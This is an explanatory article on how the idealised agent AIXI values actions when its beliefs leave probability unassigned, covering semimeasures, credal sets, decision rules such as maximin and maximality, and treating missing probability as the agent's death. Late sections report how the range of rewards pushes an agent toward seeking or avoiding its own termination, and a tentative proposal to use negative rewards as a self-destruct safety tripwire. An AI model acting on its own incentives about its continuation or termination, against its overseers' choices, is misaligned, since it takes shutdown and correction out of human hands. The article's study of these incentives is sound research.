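# Valuing actions under imprecise or incomplete beliefs in universal artificial intelligence

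## AIXI and the gap in its beliefs

Universal artificial intelligence is a branch of theoretical computer science that studies how an ideal agent would learn and act with unlimited computation. Its central model is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. AIXI starts without knowledge of its surroundings. It considers every hypothesis about them that a program can approximate, gives simpler hypotheses more weight, and revises the weights as observations come in. At each step, it takes the action with the highest expected reward. No program can compute these choices exactly, which Hutter called the model's major drawback. AIXI is therefore used as a theoretical limit, and *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) treats it as an upper bound on machine intelligence.

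An expected reward is an average of possible rewards weighted by their probabilities, which have to add up to one. AIXI's probabilities add up to less than one because some of its hypotheses predict the start of a sequence of events and then nothing, so part of the probability belongs to no outcome. The real world may also be missing from its hypotheses. Researchers have proposed several ways of valuing actions under such beliefs, and the proposals can rank the same actions differently.

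### Histories, policies and value

In AIXI's setting, an agent and an environment take turns. At step t, the agent chooses an action a_t from a finite set. The environment then returns a percept e_t, which consists of an observation o_t and, in the standard setup, a numerical reward r_t. The sequence a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 … is called the history. For a chess player, the actions are moves, the observations are the opponent's replies, and the reward might be 1 for a win and 0 at every other step.

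An agent's policy takes a history and returns the next action, or a probability for each possible action. An environment gives the probability of each possible next percept, given the history and the latest action. Together, a policy and an environment determine the probability of every finite history, which is the product of the probabilities of its successive actions and percepts.

Most textbook reinforcement learning assumes the Markov property, which means that the current state of the environment contains everything about the past that matters for the future. The history-based setting drops this assumption, so an environment may respond at step 1,000 to something the agent did at step 3, and it may contain other agents that are also learning. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) point out in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that without such assumptions, it is difficult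 to prove that an agent's behaviour is objectively optimal or that it converges to anything good.

To compare policies, one adds up their rewards. Because the interaction has no fixed end, the sum might be infinite, so one multiplies each reward r_t by a discount factor γ_t, where the factors have a finite sum. With γ_t = 2^(−t), for example, an agent that receives a reward of 1 at every step collects 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. The value of a policy in an environment is the expectation of the discounted sum γ_1 r_1 + γ_2 r_2 + …, and an optimal policy is one with the highest value. If the agent knows its environment, and the environment always returns some percept, this definition determines the value of every policy.

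### The universal mixture

AIXI does not know its environment, so it averages over candidates. The weight of a candidate depends on its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it on a fixed universal computer. Write K(ν) for the complexity of an environment ν. AIXI's belief is the universal mixture

ξ = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν,

where the sum runs over all "lower semicomputable" environments, a class that needs its own explanation below. Every extra bit of complexity halves a hypothesis's weight. AIXI is the policy that maximises the expected discounted reward sum under ξ.

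AIXI learns by Bayes' rule. When a percept arrives, AIXI multiplies the weight of each hypothesis ν by the probability that ν gave to that percept, then divides by the probability that the whole mixture gave to it. A deterministic hypothesis that predicted a different percept drops to weight zero. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes AIXI's learning as the elimination of programs inconsistent with the history, and claims that AIXI could learn any learnable task.

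A theorem supports this optimism, at least for prediction. If μ is the true hypothesis, ξ gives any string of data at least 2^(−K(μ)) times the probability that μ gives it, a property called dominance. Ray Solomonoff, who invented the universal approach to prediction in the 1960s, used dominance to derive a bound on prediction error. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* (Hutter, 2005) states the bound for binary sequences. It limits the squared difference between the predicted and the true probability of the next symbol, averaged over the sequences that μ might produce and summed over all time steps. This total is at most ½ · ln 2 · K(μ) plus a constant. If the shortest program for μ has 1,000 bits, the limit is about 347 plus the constant. Because the total is finite but covers infinitely many predictions, the errors must approach zero.

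The guarantee for an acting agent covers only the history that its own actions produce, so AIXI can stay wrong for ever about what would have happened under other actions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case that Jan Leike and Hutter constructed, the "dogmatic prior". This prior puts a very high weight on an environment that gives zero reward for ever once the agent deviates from some chosen policy. As long as the reward from that policy is not too small, AIXI follows it and never tests whether deviating really leads to zero reward.

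### Why some of the probability goes missing

A function f is lower semicomputable if a program can approximate it from below. Given an input x and a stage k, the program outputs a number; the numbers never decrease as k grows, and they converge to f(x). Each output is therefore a lower bound on f(x), but we don't know how far below f(x) it is. If a second program approximated f from above, we could run both to find f(x) to any desired precision. Hutter calls functions that can be approximated from both sides "estimable".

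An example shows why hypotheses about sequences have the weaker property. Suppose a program reads fair coin flips and prints symbols that it cannot erase. To approximate the probability that its output begins with 1, one can run it for k steps on every possible sequence of flips and add up the probabilities of the runs whose output by then begins with 1. This total rises towards the correct probability as k grows. But a run that has printed nothing so far may print a 1 later or never, and no general method can tell which.

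Now let ν(x) be the probability that the output begins with the string x. If the program were certain to keep printing, ν(x) would equal the sum of ν(xa) over all symbols a that could come next. Some runs, however, print x and then halt, or compute for ever without printing anything more. They count towards ν(x) and towards none of its continuations. A function that satisfies only the inequality

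ν(x) ≥ Σ_a ν(xa)

is a semimeasure. The difference between the two sides is the semimeasure loss at x:

L_ν(x) = ν(x) − Σ_a ν(xa).

A proper probability measure assigns 1 to the empty string, and the probability it gives each string equals the total probability of that string's one-symbol extensions. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) state in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* that, apart from a technical condition at the empty string, the lower semicomputable semimeasures are exactly the output distributions of coin-flipping programs of this kind.

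For an environment, the same inequality must hold for each action separately. After a history h and an action a, the probabilities of the possible next percepts add up to at most one, and the shortfall is 1 − Σ_e ν(e | h, a). Multiplying this shortfall by the probability of h gives the loss in the formula above. The shortfall can differ between actions, so the gap matters to decisions because an agent's choice may affect how much probability its beliefs leave unassigned.

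Keeping only the hypotheses without a gap would require an algorithm that picks out the programs certain to go on printing for ever. No such algorithm exists, a fact closely related to Alan Turing's result on the halting problem, that no program can decide in general whether other programs stop. Wyeth and Hutter conclude that the mixture has to include the hypotheses with a gap as well.

Hutter's 2005 paper shows in two steps that every lower semicomputable universal belief has a gap.

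Suppose first that such a belief exists and is a proper measure. The probabilities of all strings of length n then add up to one, so the probability of any one of them is one minus the sum of the others. Approximating the others from below therefore approximates this one from above, which makes the belief estimable.

An estimable belief, however, cannot be universal, because it fails to dominate at least one computable hypothesis. A program can estimate, to within 0.1, the probability that the belief gives to each of the two possible next symbols, write down the symbol with the smaller estimate, and repeat this forever. Each symbol written this way had a conditional probability of at most 0.6, so the belief gives the first n symbols together a probability of at most 0.6^n, which is below 10^(−22) by n = 100. The hypothesis that predicts this computable sequence with certainty is a proper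 measure. To dominate it, the belief would have to keep the probability of the first n symbols above some fixed positive weight for every n, but that probability shrinks towards zero.

So a belief about sequences cannot be universal, lower semicomputable and free of loss all at once. Solomonoff's construction gives up the last of these, and AIXI inherits the choice. In Solomonoff's case the loss is everywhere: for every finite string some program prints exactly that string and then falls silent, and every such program has a positive weight. (The weights 2^(−K(ν)) also add up to less than one. Dividing the mixture by its value on the empty string repairs that much and leaves every conditional probability as it was, but the losses further along remain.)

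### A belief that loses half its probability at the start

Wyeth and Hutter give a very small example of a semimeasure that is convenient for comparing definitions of value. It assigns 1 to the empty string and 2^(−length(x) − 1) to every other binary string x.

| Length of string | Number of strings | Value of each | Sum of values | Loss at each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
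| 2 | 4 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | 1/16 | 1/2 | 0 |

The empty string has the value 1, but the two strings of length one have the value 1/4 each, so half the probability is lost before the first symbol. No more is lost after that, because a string of length n ≥ 1 has the value 2^(−n−1) and its two continuations have the value 2^(−n−2) each, which adds up to the same amount.

One program that behaves like this starts by flipping a fair coin. On heads it runs forever and prints nothing, and on tails it prints the results of further fair flips without end. Anyone who has seen a first symbol knows that the coin came up tails, so the conditional probability of each later symbol is exactly 1/2. The probabilities of 0 and 1 fall short of 1 only at the first symbol, where half of the probability goes to neither.

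### When the true environment is not a hypothesis

Whether a belief is missing probability depends only on the belief itself. A belief can also be inadequate because the agent's hypotheses don't include the true environment. Convergence results for Bayesian learners normally require the true environment to be among the hypotheses, an assumption called realizability.

A simple example shows what can go wrong without it. An agent considers two hypotheses about a sequence, with equal weight at the start: a coin that gives 0 with probability 3/4, and a coin that gives 0 with probability 1/4. The actual sequence is 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. Whenever the agent has seen as many 0s as 1s, it considers the two coins equally likely and gives the next 0 a probability of 1/2. After that 0 arrives, it considers the first coin three times as likely as the second, and gives another 0 a probability of 3/4 ·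 3/4 + 1/4 · 1/4 = 5/8, but the next symbol is always 1. The agent repeats this error forever, even though its probabilities always sum to one and it applies Bayes' rule correctly.

If a Turing machine can simulate every physical process, then, as Genewein and colleagues observe, AIXI's hypothesis class covers every environment that could physically exist. The exception is a world that contains something as complex as AIXI. AIXI's own policy is not lower semicomputable, so Meulemans and colleagues conclude that an environment containing a second AIXI agent lies outside the class. The theorem that predictions converge to the truth then no longer applies. An environment containing a slightly suboptimal AIXI also lies outside the class, because with an infinite horizon, a version that tolerates a small error is computable in the limit but still not lower semicomputable.

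Nobody can build AIXI, but learners that could exist have a similar gap in their beliefs. A learner that averages over all programs up to some limit on running time will generally need more time than the limit allows, so a second learner of the same design falls outside the first one's hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues call the assumption that a learner's belief gives the truth some weight "notoriously hard to satisfy" for large hypothesis classes. Game theorists call this difficulty the grain of truth problem, and the best-known solution widens the class with a device called a reflective oracle.

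Neither shortfall implies the other. The agent with two coins has no gap in its belief, but its hypotheses do not include the true environment. Conversely, if the program that stops producing output on heads generates the data, AIXI's class contains the true environment, which itself has a gap.

### What an action is worth

Wyeth and Hutter distinguish two readings of the probability that a semimeasure loses. The readings can be hard to tell apart, because the numbers are the same under both and a semimeasure does not include an explanation of the loss. On the literal reading, a hypothesis that stops predicting describes a world in which the sequence stops. For an acting agent, *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) identifies this with the agent's death. On the other reading, the hypothesis is a forecasting tool that can make no further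 predictions. The world goes on, and the missing probability represents something about which the agent has no opinion.

The choice of reading affects what an agent does. Suppose an agent's belief about the next symbol is the half-lost semimeasure. It can accept a payment of 0.4 now or take a bet that pays 1 if the first symbol is 1 and nothing otherwise. The belief assigns probability 1/4 to the winning symbol and 1/4 to the losing one. If the agent treats the missing half as the probability that the sequence ends before its first symbol, the bet is worth 1/4 and it should take the 0.4. If it rescales the two probabilities to sum to one, the bet is worth 1/2 and it should bet. If it admits every way of dividing the missing half between the symbols, it holds a set of probabilities (a credal set). The bet is then worth anything from 1/4 to 3/4, and the agent needs a further rule to choose.

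With proper probabilities, two standard formulas for value are equivalent. One weights each reward by the probability of reaching it, and the other weights the total reward of each complete history by the probability of that history. Martin and colleagues note a proof by Leike and Hutter that the corresponding formulas are not equivalent for mixtures of semimeasures. Telling AIXI to maximise expected reward is therefore an incomplete instruction, because one must first decide what an action is worth when the belief does not determine an expectation.

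## Sets of probabilities and the rules for choosing with them

If an agent can say only that a bet is worth between 1/4 and 3/4, it cannot use expected value to compare the bet with a sure payment of 0.4. Economists, statisticians and philosophers worked on this problem long before it came up for AIXI. They often trace it to the economist Frank Knight, who separated risk, where people know the probabilities of the possible outcomes (as in roulette), from uncertainty, where they do not (as when investing in an untried invention). The terms vary between fields. Bradley notes in *Scientific Uncertainty and Decision Making* that physicists say "uncertainty" when they know the probabilities and "ambiguity" when they do not.

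### Ellsberg's urn

Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) describes choices in which many reasonable people deliberately break the statistician Leonard Savage's rules of rational choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives one version. An urn contains 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one marble, and a winning bet on its color pays, say, $100.

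People first choose between a bet on red and a bet on blue. They then choose between a bet that wins on red or yellow and a bet that wins on blue or yellow. Many prefer red first and blue-or-yellow second, each time taking the bet whose chance of winning they know (1/3 for red and 2/3 for blue-or-yellow).

No probabilities r, b and y for the three colours can justify both choices. Preferring red to blue requires r > b. Preferring blue-or-yellow to red-or-yellow requires b + y > r + y, and therefore b > r. A different attitude to money can't justify both choices either, because every bet pays either $100 or nothing.

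Many experimental subjects choose this way, although some later experiments found the pattern less often. The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argue that single probabilities can still explain these choices. People may suspect that anyone who offers them a bet has some advantage over them, and this suspicion can lead an agent with ordinary probabilities to choose the same way.

A set of probabilities can explain the choices without assuming the suspicion. Suppose a person gives red a probability of 1/3, allows any probability from 0 to 2/3 for blue, and values each bet at its lowest expected payoff. Red is then worth $33.33 and blue $0, while blue-or-yellow is worth $66.67 and red-or-yellow $33.33.

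### Credal sets

In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) define a credal set as a nonempty closed convex set of probability distributions. They credit the term to the philosopher Isaac Levi and the general theory to the statistician Peter Walley. A closed set includes its boundary, so in the finite examples here, some member of the set gives the lowest expected payoff. A convex set contains every weighted average of its members.

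Convexity is a substantial assumption. Suppose two forecasters both consider two events independent, but one gives each event a probability of 1/3 and the other gives each 2/3. The average of their opinions gives each event a probability of 1/2 and gives 5/18 to both happening together, whereas independence would require 1/4. A convex set that contains both opinions must also contain this average, even though both forecasters agree that the events are independent. However, adding averages does not change the lowest and highest expectations, because the expectation under an average lies between the expectations under the two opinions.

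The lower expectation of an action is its smallest expected payoff over the credal set, and the upper expectation is its largest. In an example with two states, s1 has a probability p between 0.2 and 0.6, and s2 has probability 1 − p. The agent's choice does not affect p, and the payoffs are in units of utility.

| Action | Payoff in s1 | Payoff in s2 | Expected payoff | Lower | Upper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
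| A | 10 | 0 | 10p | 2 | 6 |
| B | 0 | 8 | 8(1 − p) | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Walley interpreted the lower expectation as the highest price an agent would pay for an uncertain payoff, and the upper expectation as the lowest price at which it would sell. This agent would buy the payoff of A for up to 2 and sell it for 6 or more, so at a price of 4 it would do neither.

Bruno de Finetti's classical argument for single probabilities assumes that an agent's buying and selling prices for a bet are equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix* explains what follows without that assumption. Suppose an agent accepts every bet that always wins, no bet that always loses, and all sums and positive multiples of the bets it accepts. Its buying prices are then the lower expectations of some set of probabilities (a credal set), so avoiding incoherence does not require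 a single probability.

### Capacities and the Choquet integral

Another way to express an imprecise belief is to give each event one number and let the numbers fail to add up. A capacity v gives 0 to the impossible event and 1 to the certain event, and it never gives an event less than it gives to a part of that event. For Ellsberg's urn, v can record the guaranteed chance of each event:

- v(red) = 1/3 and v(blue) = v(yellow) = 0
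- v(red or blue) = v(red or yellow) = 1/3
- v(blue or yellow) = 2/3

A capacity is convex if all events E and F satisfy

v(E ∪ F) + v(E ∩ F) ≥ v(E) + v(F).

For two events that cannot happen together, this means the combined event gets at least the sum of their numbers. The capacity v for the urn is convex. Its core is the set of all probability distributions that give every event at least the value v gives it. The core contains every distribution with 1/3 on red, however it divides the other 2/3 between blue and yellow.

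To find the value of an action, one might try weighting the payoff in each state by the capacity of that state. With the urn, this would value a sure payment of 3 at 3 · 1/3 + 0 + 0 = 1, which is absurd. The Choquet integral solves the problem by adding up the payoff in layers. Suppose an action pays 9 on red, 6 on blue and 3 on yellow. The agent receives 3 whatever happens, another 3 if the marble is red or blue, and a further 3 if it is red. The integral is therefore

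3 · 1 + 3 · v(red or blue) + 3 · v(red) = 3 + 1 + 1 = 5.

In general, one orders the states so that the payoffs satisfy x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ … ≥ xₙ ≥ 0, sets xₙ₊₁ = 0, and computes

Σ (xᵢ − xᵢ₊₁) · v({s₁, …, sᵢ}).

The core gives the same answer. If blue has probability b, the expected payoff is 9 · 1/3 + 6b + 3(2/3 − b) = 5 + 3b, which has a minimum of 5 at b = 0. David Schmeidler proved the general theorem, which Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, restate: for a convex capacity, the Choquet integral equals the lowest expectation over the core. (A semimeasure also has a core, so the theorem bears on AIXI's beliefs.)

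Credal sets can express more than convex capacities. Gilboa and Schmeidler point out that a credal set may be smaller than the core of the capacity it generates. Suppose the possible outcomes are red, blue and yellow, and an agent knows only that red and blue are equally likely. A bet that wins 1 on red and loses 1 on blue has an expectation of exactly 0 under every distribution in the credal set. The capacity contains only the lowest probability of each event, which is not enough to recover that red and blue are equally likely. Its core therefore also includes the distribution with 0 on red, 1/2 on blue and 1/2 on yellow, under which the bet loses 1/2 on average. An agent that replaces its credal set with the capacity can become more pessimistic without learning anything.

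### Choosing among A, B and C

The maximin rule chooses the action with the highest lower expectation. In the example, this is C, with a lower expectation of 4. *Decision Making under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares this rule to a game against nature, in which nature picks the worst distribution for the agent. The maximax rule chooses the action with the highest upper expectation, which is B, with an upper expectation of 6.4.

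Leonid Hurwicz's rule averages the lower and upper expectations, with weight α on the lower. The values are then 6 − 4α for A, 6.4 − 3.2α for B, and 4 for C. B is best if α is below 3/4, and C is best if it is above.

Under Savage's minimax regret rule, the agent chooses the action whose largest regret over the set of probabilities is smallest. An action's regret at a given probability is the highest expected payoff available at that probability minus the action's own expected payoff. The largest regret is 4.4 for A (at p = 0.2), 2.8 for B (at p = 0.6) and 2.4 for C (at p = 0.2), so the agent chooses C.

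Two other rules may permit more than one action. Levi's rule, E-admissibility, permits an action if it has the highest expected payoff under at least one probability in the set. It permits both A and B, because B is best when p is below 4/9 and A is best when p is above 4/9. It never permits C, because the better of A and B always has an expected payoff of at least 40/9, or about 4.44, which is more than C's.

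Maximality, which Walley favoured, excludes an action only if a single alternative has a higher expected payoff under every probability in the set. A beats C only if p is above 0.4, B beats C only if p is below 0.5, and A beats B only if p is above 4/9. These thresholds all lie between 0.2 and 0.6, so no action beats another at every p in the set, and all three actions are maximal. C is maximal but not E-admissible, because A or B beats it at every p in the set but neither does so at all of them. The economist Truman Bewley based a theory of choice on the same unanimity requirement in 1986.

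| Rule | Permitted actions |
|---|---|
| Maximin | C |
| Maximax | B |
| Hurwicz, α < 3/4 | B |
| Hurwicz, α > 3/4 | C |
| Minimax regret | C |
| E-admissibility | A, B |
| Maximality | A, B, C |

Troffaes also discusses a weaker test, interval dominance, which excludes an action only if its upper expectation is below the lower expectation of some alternative. In his example, a coin lands heads with a probability between 0.28 and 0.7. One action pays 4.1 on heads and loses 0.3 on tails, and another pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails. The second has a higher expected payoff under every probability in the set, by at least 0.02. Maximality therefore excludes the first action, but interval dominance keeps it because their ranges of expected payoff overlap.

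The results for C change if the agent can randomise. Suppose it chooses A with probability 4/9 and B with probability 5/9. Its expected payoff is 4/9 · 10 = 40/9 in s1 and 5/9 · 8 = 40/9 in s2, or about 4.44 in either state. C pays only 4, so the mixture beats it under every probability. C is therefore no longer maximal, and maximin now chooses the mixture. No other mixture guarantees more, because at p = 4/9 A and B are both worth 40/9 and C is worth less.

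This guarantee holds only if p does not depend on the result of the randomisation. If an adversary could see which action came up and then choose p, A would be worth 2 and B would be worth 3.2. The mixture would then be worth only about 2.67, and C would again be the maximin choice.

The rules also respond differently to new information. Troffaes notes that under E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance, shrinking the credal set never adds a permitted action. Maximin lacks this property. If the agent learns that p is at most 0.45, the lower expectation of B rises to 4.4 and maximin switches from C to B.

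### The axioms behind maximin

Gilboa and Schmeidler asked which preferences are equivalent to following maximin. In their framework, an act assigns a lottery over outcomes to each state, so one can mix two acts by mixing their lotteries state by state. The version that Gilboa and Schmeidler published in 1989 has six axioms, which in words are:

1. The agent can compare any two acts, and its preferences are transitive.
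2. If the agent prefers f to g, it still does after mixing both, in the same proportion, with an act whose lottery is the same in every state (certainty independence).
3. If f is better than g and g is better than h, some mixture of f and h is better than g and some other mixture is worse (continuity).
4. If f is at least as good as g in every state, f is at least as good overall (monotonicity).
5. If the agent is indifferent between f and g, every mixture of them is at least as good as either (uncertainty aversion).
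6. The agent is not indifferent between all acts.

Preferences satisfy the first five axioms exactly when there are a utility function and a closed convex set of probabilities such that the preferences rank actions by their lowest expected utility over the set. The sixth axiom makes the set unique.

The fifth axiom expresses aversion to uncertainty. In the example above, A has a lower expectation of 2, and so does an action that pays 5 in s2 and nothing in s1. An equal mixture of the two has an expected payoff of 5 in s1 and 2.5 in s2, so its lower expectation is 0.2 · 5 + 0.8 · 2.5 = 3. The mixture is worth more than either action because each pays off where the other does not. The standard independence axiom rules out this gain from hedging because it applies to mixtures with any act, so Gilboa and Schmeidler restrict it to mixtures with acts that give the same result in every state.

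If the agent were always indifferent between the mixture and the two acts, the other axioms would reduce the set to a single probability. If it never preferred the mixture to the acts, the other axioms would yield maximax. So the theorem gives a sceptic no independent reason to be pessimistic, because the pessimism is already in the fifth axiom. But someone who accepts all the axioms must use maximin to be consistent.

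Defenders of the permissive rules reject the first axiom. They distinguish indifference from indecision. If an agent is indifferent between two actions, any small improvement to one should settle the choice. But if we add 0.1 to both payoffs of A, B still has a higher expected payoff at p = 0.2 and A at p = 0.6, so an agent that requires unanimity remains undecided.

### Elga's two bets

A well-known objection to imprecise beliefs concerns agents that choose more than once. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) considers an agent that knows it will be offered two bets in quick succession. The first loses $10 if it rains tomorrow and wins $15 otherwise. The second wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 otherwise. The agent cares only about money, and its opinion about the rain does not change between the offers. Accepting both bets gains $5 whether or not it rains, so Elga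 holds that no perfectly rational agent would refuse both.

Suppose an agent is offered two bets. The first loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't, and the second wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5. An agent with a single probability of rain has no reason to refuse both, because it rejects the first only if that probability is at least 60% and the second only if it is at most 40%. Now suppose the agent's probabilities run from 10% to 80%. The first bet then has an expected value between −$5 and $12.50, and the second between −$7.50 and $10. If the agent considers each offer separately, E-admissibility and maximality both permit it to refuse both bets. It loses no money by doing so, but it forgoes the sure $5.

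Elga argues that stricter rules fail too. One rule has the agent price every bet at the midpoint of its range, here 45%. But if the evidence is too vague to fix a probability, it is odd for it to fix a price to the penny. Under another rule, refusing the first bet narrows the agent's range to between 60% and 80%, so that it accepts the second. The agent then changes its opinion about the weather without any evidence about it. A third kind of rule forbids refusing both bets, or requires the agent to plan to avoid doing so. Refusing the second bet is then wrong only if the agent has refused the first. Elga objects that the second bet has the same consequences in either case, and the agent cares about nothing else.

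Elga (2012) concedes in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* that maximin escapes his argument if the agent foresees its own later choices. Such an agent knows that if it accepts the first bet, it will accept the second to turn a possible loss into a sure $5, and that if it refuses the first, it will refuse the second and end with nothing. It therefore accepts both. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also disputes that Elga's principle defeats imprecise models.

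One drawback of this escape, mentioned in the errata, is that maximin sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid information. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and a coin of completely unknown bias. The agent can choose between a bet that pays 10 if the fair coin lands heads and a sure 4. The bet is worth 5, so the agent would take it. Before choosing, it can learn whether the two coins landed the same way. If they did, the probability that the fair coin landed heads equals the unknown probability that the other coin landed heads, which could be anything from 0 to 1. If they did not, the range is also 0 to 1. Either answer therefore widens the probability of heads from exactly 1/2 to the full range, which philosophers call dilation. The bet's lower expectation falls to 0, so the agent takes the 4. An agent that foresees this would pay almost 1 to avoid learning whether the coins matched.

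Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, defend the permissive rules and argue that Elga's assumptions about sequences of choices are too strong. They add that his argument would also rule out incomparable goods of any kind, so it seems to prove too much. Rinard (2015), in *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities*, responds to Elga with a new decision rule, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an argument that this rule has difficulty with a version of Ellsberg's choices.

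Both problems disappear if the agent chooses a complete plan in advance and follows it. Refusing both of Elga's bets is then worse than accepting both under every rule above, because accepting both pays $5 more whether or not it rains. In the example with the two coins, the agent can plan to bet on heads whatever it learns, which keeps the value of 5. After hearing the result, however, it would rather abandon the plan and take the 4. This remaining difficulty of keeping to a plan matters for AIXI-like agents because their policies cover every possible history.

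### Which rules an optimiser can use

AIXI takes the action with the highest value, so its definition must assign a number to each action. Expected utility, maximin, maximax and Hurwicz's rule all do this, and the number each gives an action does not depend on which other actions are available.

The number that minimax regret assigns to an action depends on which other actions are available. If A is removed, the largest shortfall of B drops from 2.8 to 0.8, while that of C stays at 2.4. The agent then switches from C to B, even though it would not have chosen A.

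Maximality and interval dominance give only a partial order, so some pairs of actions are unranked. E-admissibility can't be derived from a ranking of pairs, because it permits C when the only alternative is A or the only alternative is B, but not when both are available. An optimiser that uses any of these rules needs another way to choose among the permitted actions. Levi added conditions that depend on the agent's values, and Bewley proposed that the agent keep its current course unless an alternative is better under every probability in the set.

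## Turning the belief into a proper probability: death, normalisation and completion

An agent whose probabilities add up to one can maximise expected reward without the rules for credal sets. One response to a semimeasure is therefore to assign its missing probability to particular outcomes. Martin and colleagues assign it to the agent's death, while Solomonoff divided it among the outcomes that the belief still predicts. A more recent construction uses a hypothetical device called a reflective oracle to assign it. These methods can give the same action very different values.

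### Iterative and recursive value

Write ν^π(h) for the probability of the history h when the policy π acts in the environment ν. The iterative value fixes a horizon m, weights the total reward of each history of length m by that history's probability, and then lets m grow:

V_iter = lim (m → ∞) Σ_{h of length m} ν^π(h) · (γ_1 r_1 + … + γ_m r_m).

The recursive value weights each single reward by the probability of the history that ends with it:

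V_rec = Σ_t Σ_{h of length t} ν^π(h) · γ_t r_t.

One can also compute this sum step by step, which explains the name. If W(h) is the value still to come after h, and the policy's next action is a, then

W(h) = Σ_e ν(e | h, a) · (γ_t r_t + W(hae)).

If ν is a proper measure, the probability of a short history equals the total probability of its extensions to length m, and the two definitions agree. If ν loses probability, the extensions have less total probability than the short history. A history that stops after five steps contributes its five rewards to the recursive value, but the iterative value excludes them once m exceeds 5.

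This difference can change which action has the higher value. Let γ_t = 2^(−t), and suppose that one action pays 1 and then ends the history, while another pays 0.4 at every step forever. The recursive value of the first action is 1/2, which is higher than the second action's 0.4. The iterative value of the first action is 0, because every history that begins with it ends, so the second action is better. Wyeth and Hutter treat the recursive value as the standard one, and Martin and colleagues use it too.

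### Death as missing probability

If the environment returns no percept, the agent's policy has no input and the agent can never act again. Martin and colleagues call this event death, so the probability of dying after an action is the amount by which the probabilities of the possible next percepts fall short of summing to one. The definition is general because, for any sequence of death probabilities, some semimeasure has exactly those shortfalls.

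A more familiar way to model death is an absorbing state, from which the agent cannot return and in which it receives the same percept for ever. Martin and colleagues prove that the two models are equivalent for an agent that maximises recursive value, provided that the absorbing state pays 0. Their proof turns any environment μ into a proper measure μ′ as follows:

1. Add a new percept, the death percept, with a reward of 0.
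2. Leave the probabilities of all other percepts as they are.
3. Give the death percept the probability that μ leaves unassigned.
4. Once the death percept has occurred, give it probability 1 at every later step.

Any policy has the same recursive value in μ and μ′. A history that ends in an ordinary percept cannot contain the death percept, so it has the same probability and the same last reward in both environments. A history that ends in the death percept exists only in μ′, and its last reward is 0, so it adds nothing to the value there.

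Wyeth and Hutter give a version of this idea without rewards. A semimeasure that assigns 1 to the empty string determines exactly one probability measure over finite and infinite sequences under which the probability of stopping at x equals the semimeasure loss at x. The death reading therefore leads back to ordinary expected utility, as long as one can assign a utility to each history that stops.

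### The hidden zero

The recursive value implicitly gives death a reward of 0, although this number appears nowhere in the agent's definition. In most reinforcement learning, adding the same constant to every reward doesn't affect decisions, because it changes the value of every policy equally. With a semimeasure it can affect them, because the reward for being dead stays at 0 while all other rewards change.

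Suppose an agent can either carry on, receiving a reward of 0.3 at every step, or take an action that ends the history at once. With discount factors that add up to 1, carrying on is worth 0.3 and ending is worth 0. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, carrying on is worth −0.7 while ending is still worth 0, so the agent ends the history.

Martin and colleagues prove this pattern for an agent that knows its environment and has at least one action of non-zero value. If rewards are bounded and non-negative, the agent never takes an action that leads to certain immediate death. If they are bounded and negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Death is the worst outcome when rewards range from 0 to 1, as they usually do, and the best when they range from −1 to 0.

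The guarantee for non-negative rewards covers only certain death. Suppose one action gives a reward of 0.5 at every step for ever, and another kills the agent at once with probability 0.1 but otherwise gives a reward of 1 at every step for ever. The agent takes the risk, because the expected reward per step is 0.9 rather than 0.5. A designer who doesn't want the range of rewards to determine such trade-offs can add an explicit death state and choose its reward.

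Martin and colleagues suggest that the dependence on the reward range might also serve as a safety device. An agent with negative rewards would have an incentive to destroy itself once it became competent enough, perhaps before it could improve itself to a dangerous level. Unlike other tripwires, this one would not need a list of forbidden behaviour that a clever agent might evade. They call the proposal tentative and concede that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk, since someone would have to give it a relatively safe way to destroy itself.

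### Survival as evidence of safety

AIXI does not know its environment, so it has to estimate its chance of dying. If the true environment is computable and never loses probability, AIXI's estimate tends to zero along its history, as it should. The surprising results concern environments in which the agent can die.

Let μ be such an environment, and let μ_norm be its safe counterpart, which gives the possible percepts the same relative probabilities but always returns one of them. Each time the agent survives a risk of death, Bayes' rule shifts weight from μ to μ_norm, because μ_norm gave the observed percept a higher probability. If the risk is 1/10 per step, then after 50 steps the weight of μ relative to μ_norm has fallen to 0.9^50 of its original value, or about 1/194. Only the agent's death could count as evidence for μ, and the agent cannot learn from that. Martin and colleagues identify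 this as an observation selection effect, because the agent only sees histories in which it has survived.

They also prove that if μ is computable, AIXI's predictions converge to those of μ_norm, and its estimate of the chance of death tends to zero, whatever actions it takes. The proof bounds the total expected squared error by ln 2 · K(μ_norm). The theorem holds with probability one under the true environment. But if the true risk of death stays at 1/10 per step, the agent survives forever with probability zero, so a claim about the limit tells us little. The proof also bounds the error under μ_norm, so the estimate also tends to zero along typical histories of μ_norm, in which the agent keeps surviving by luck.

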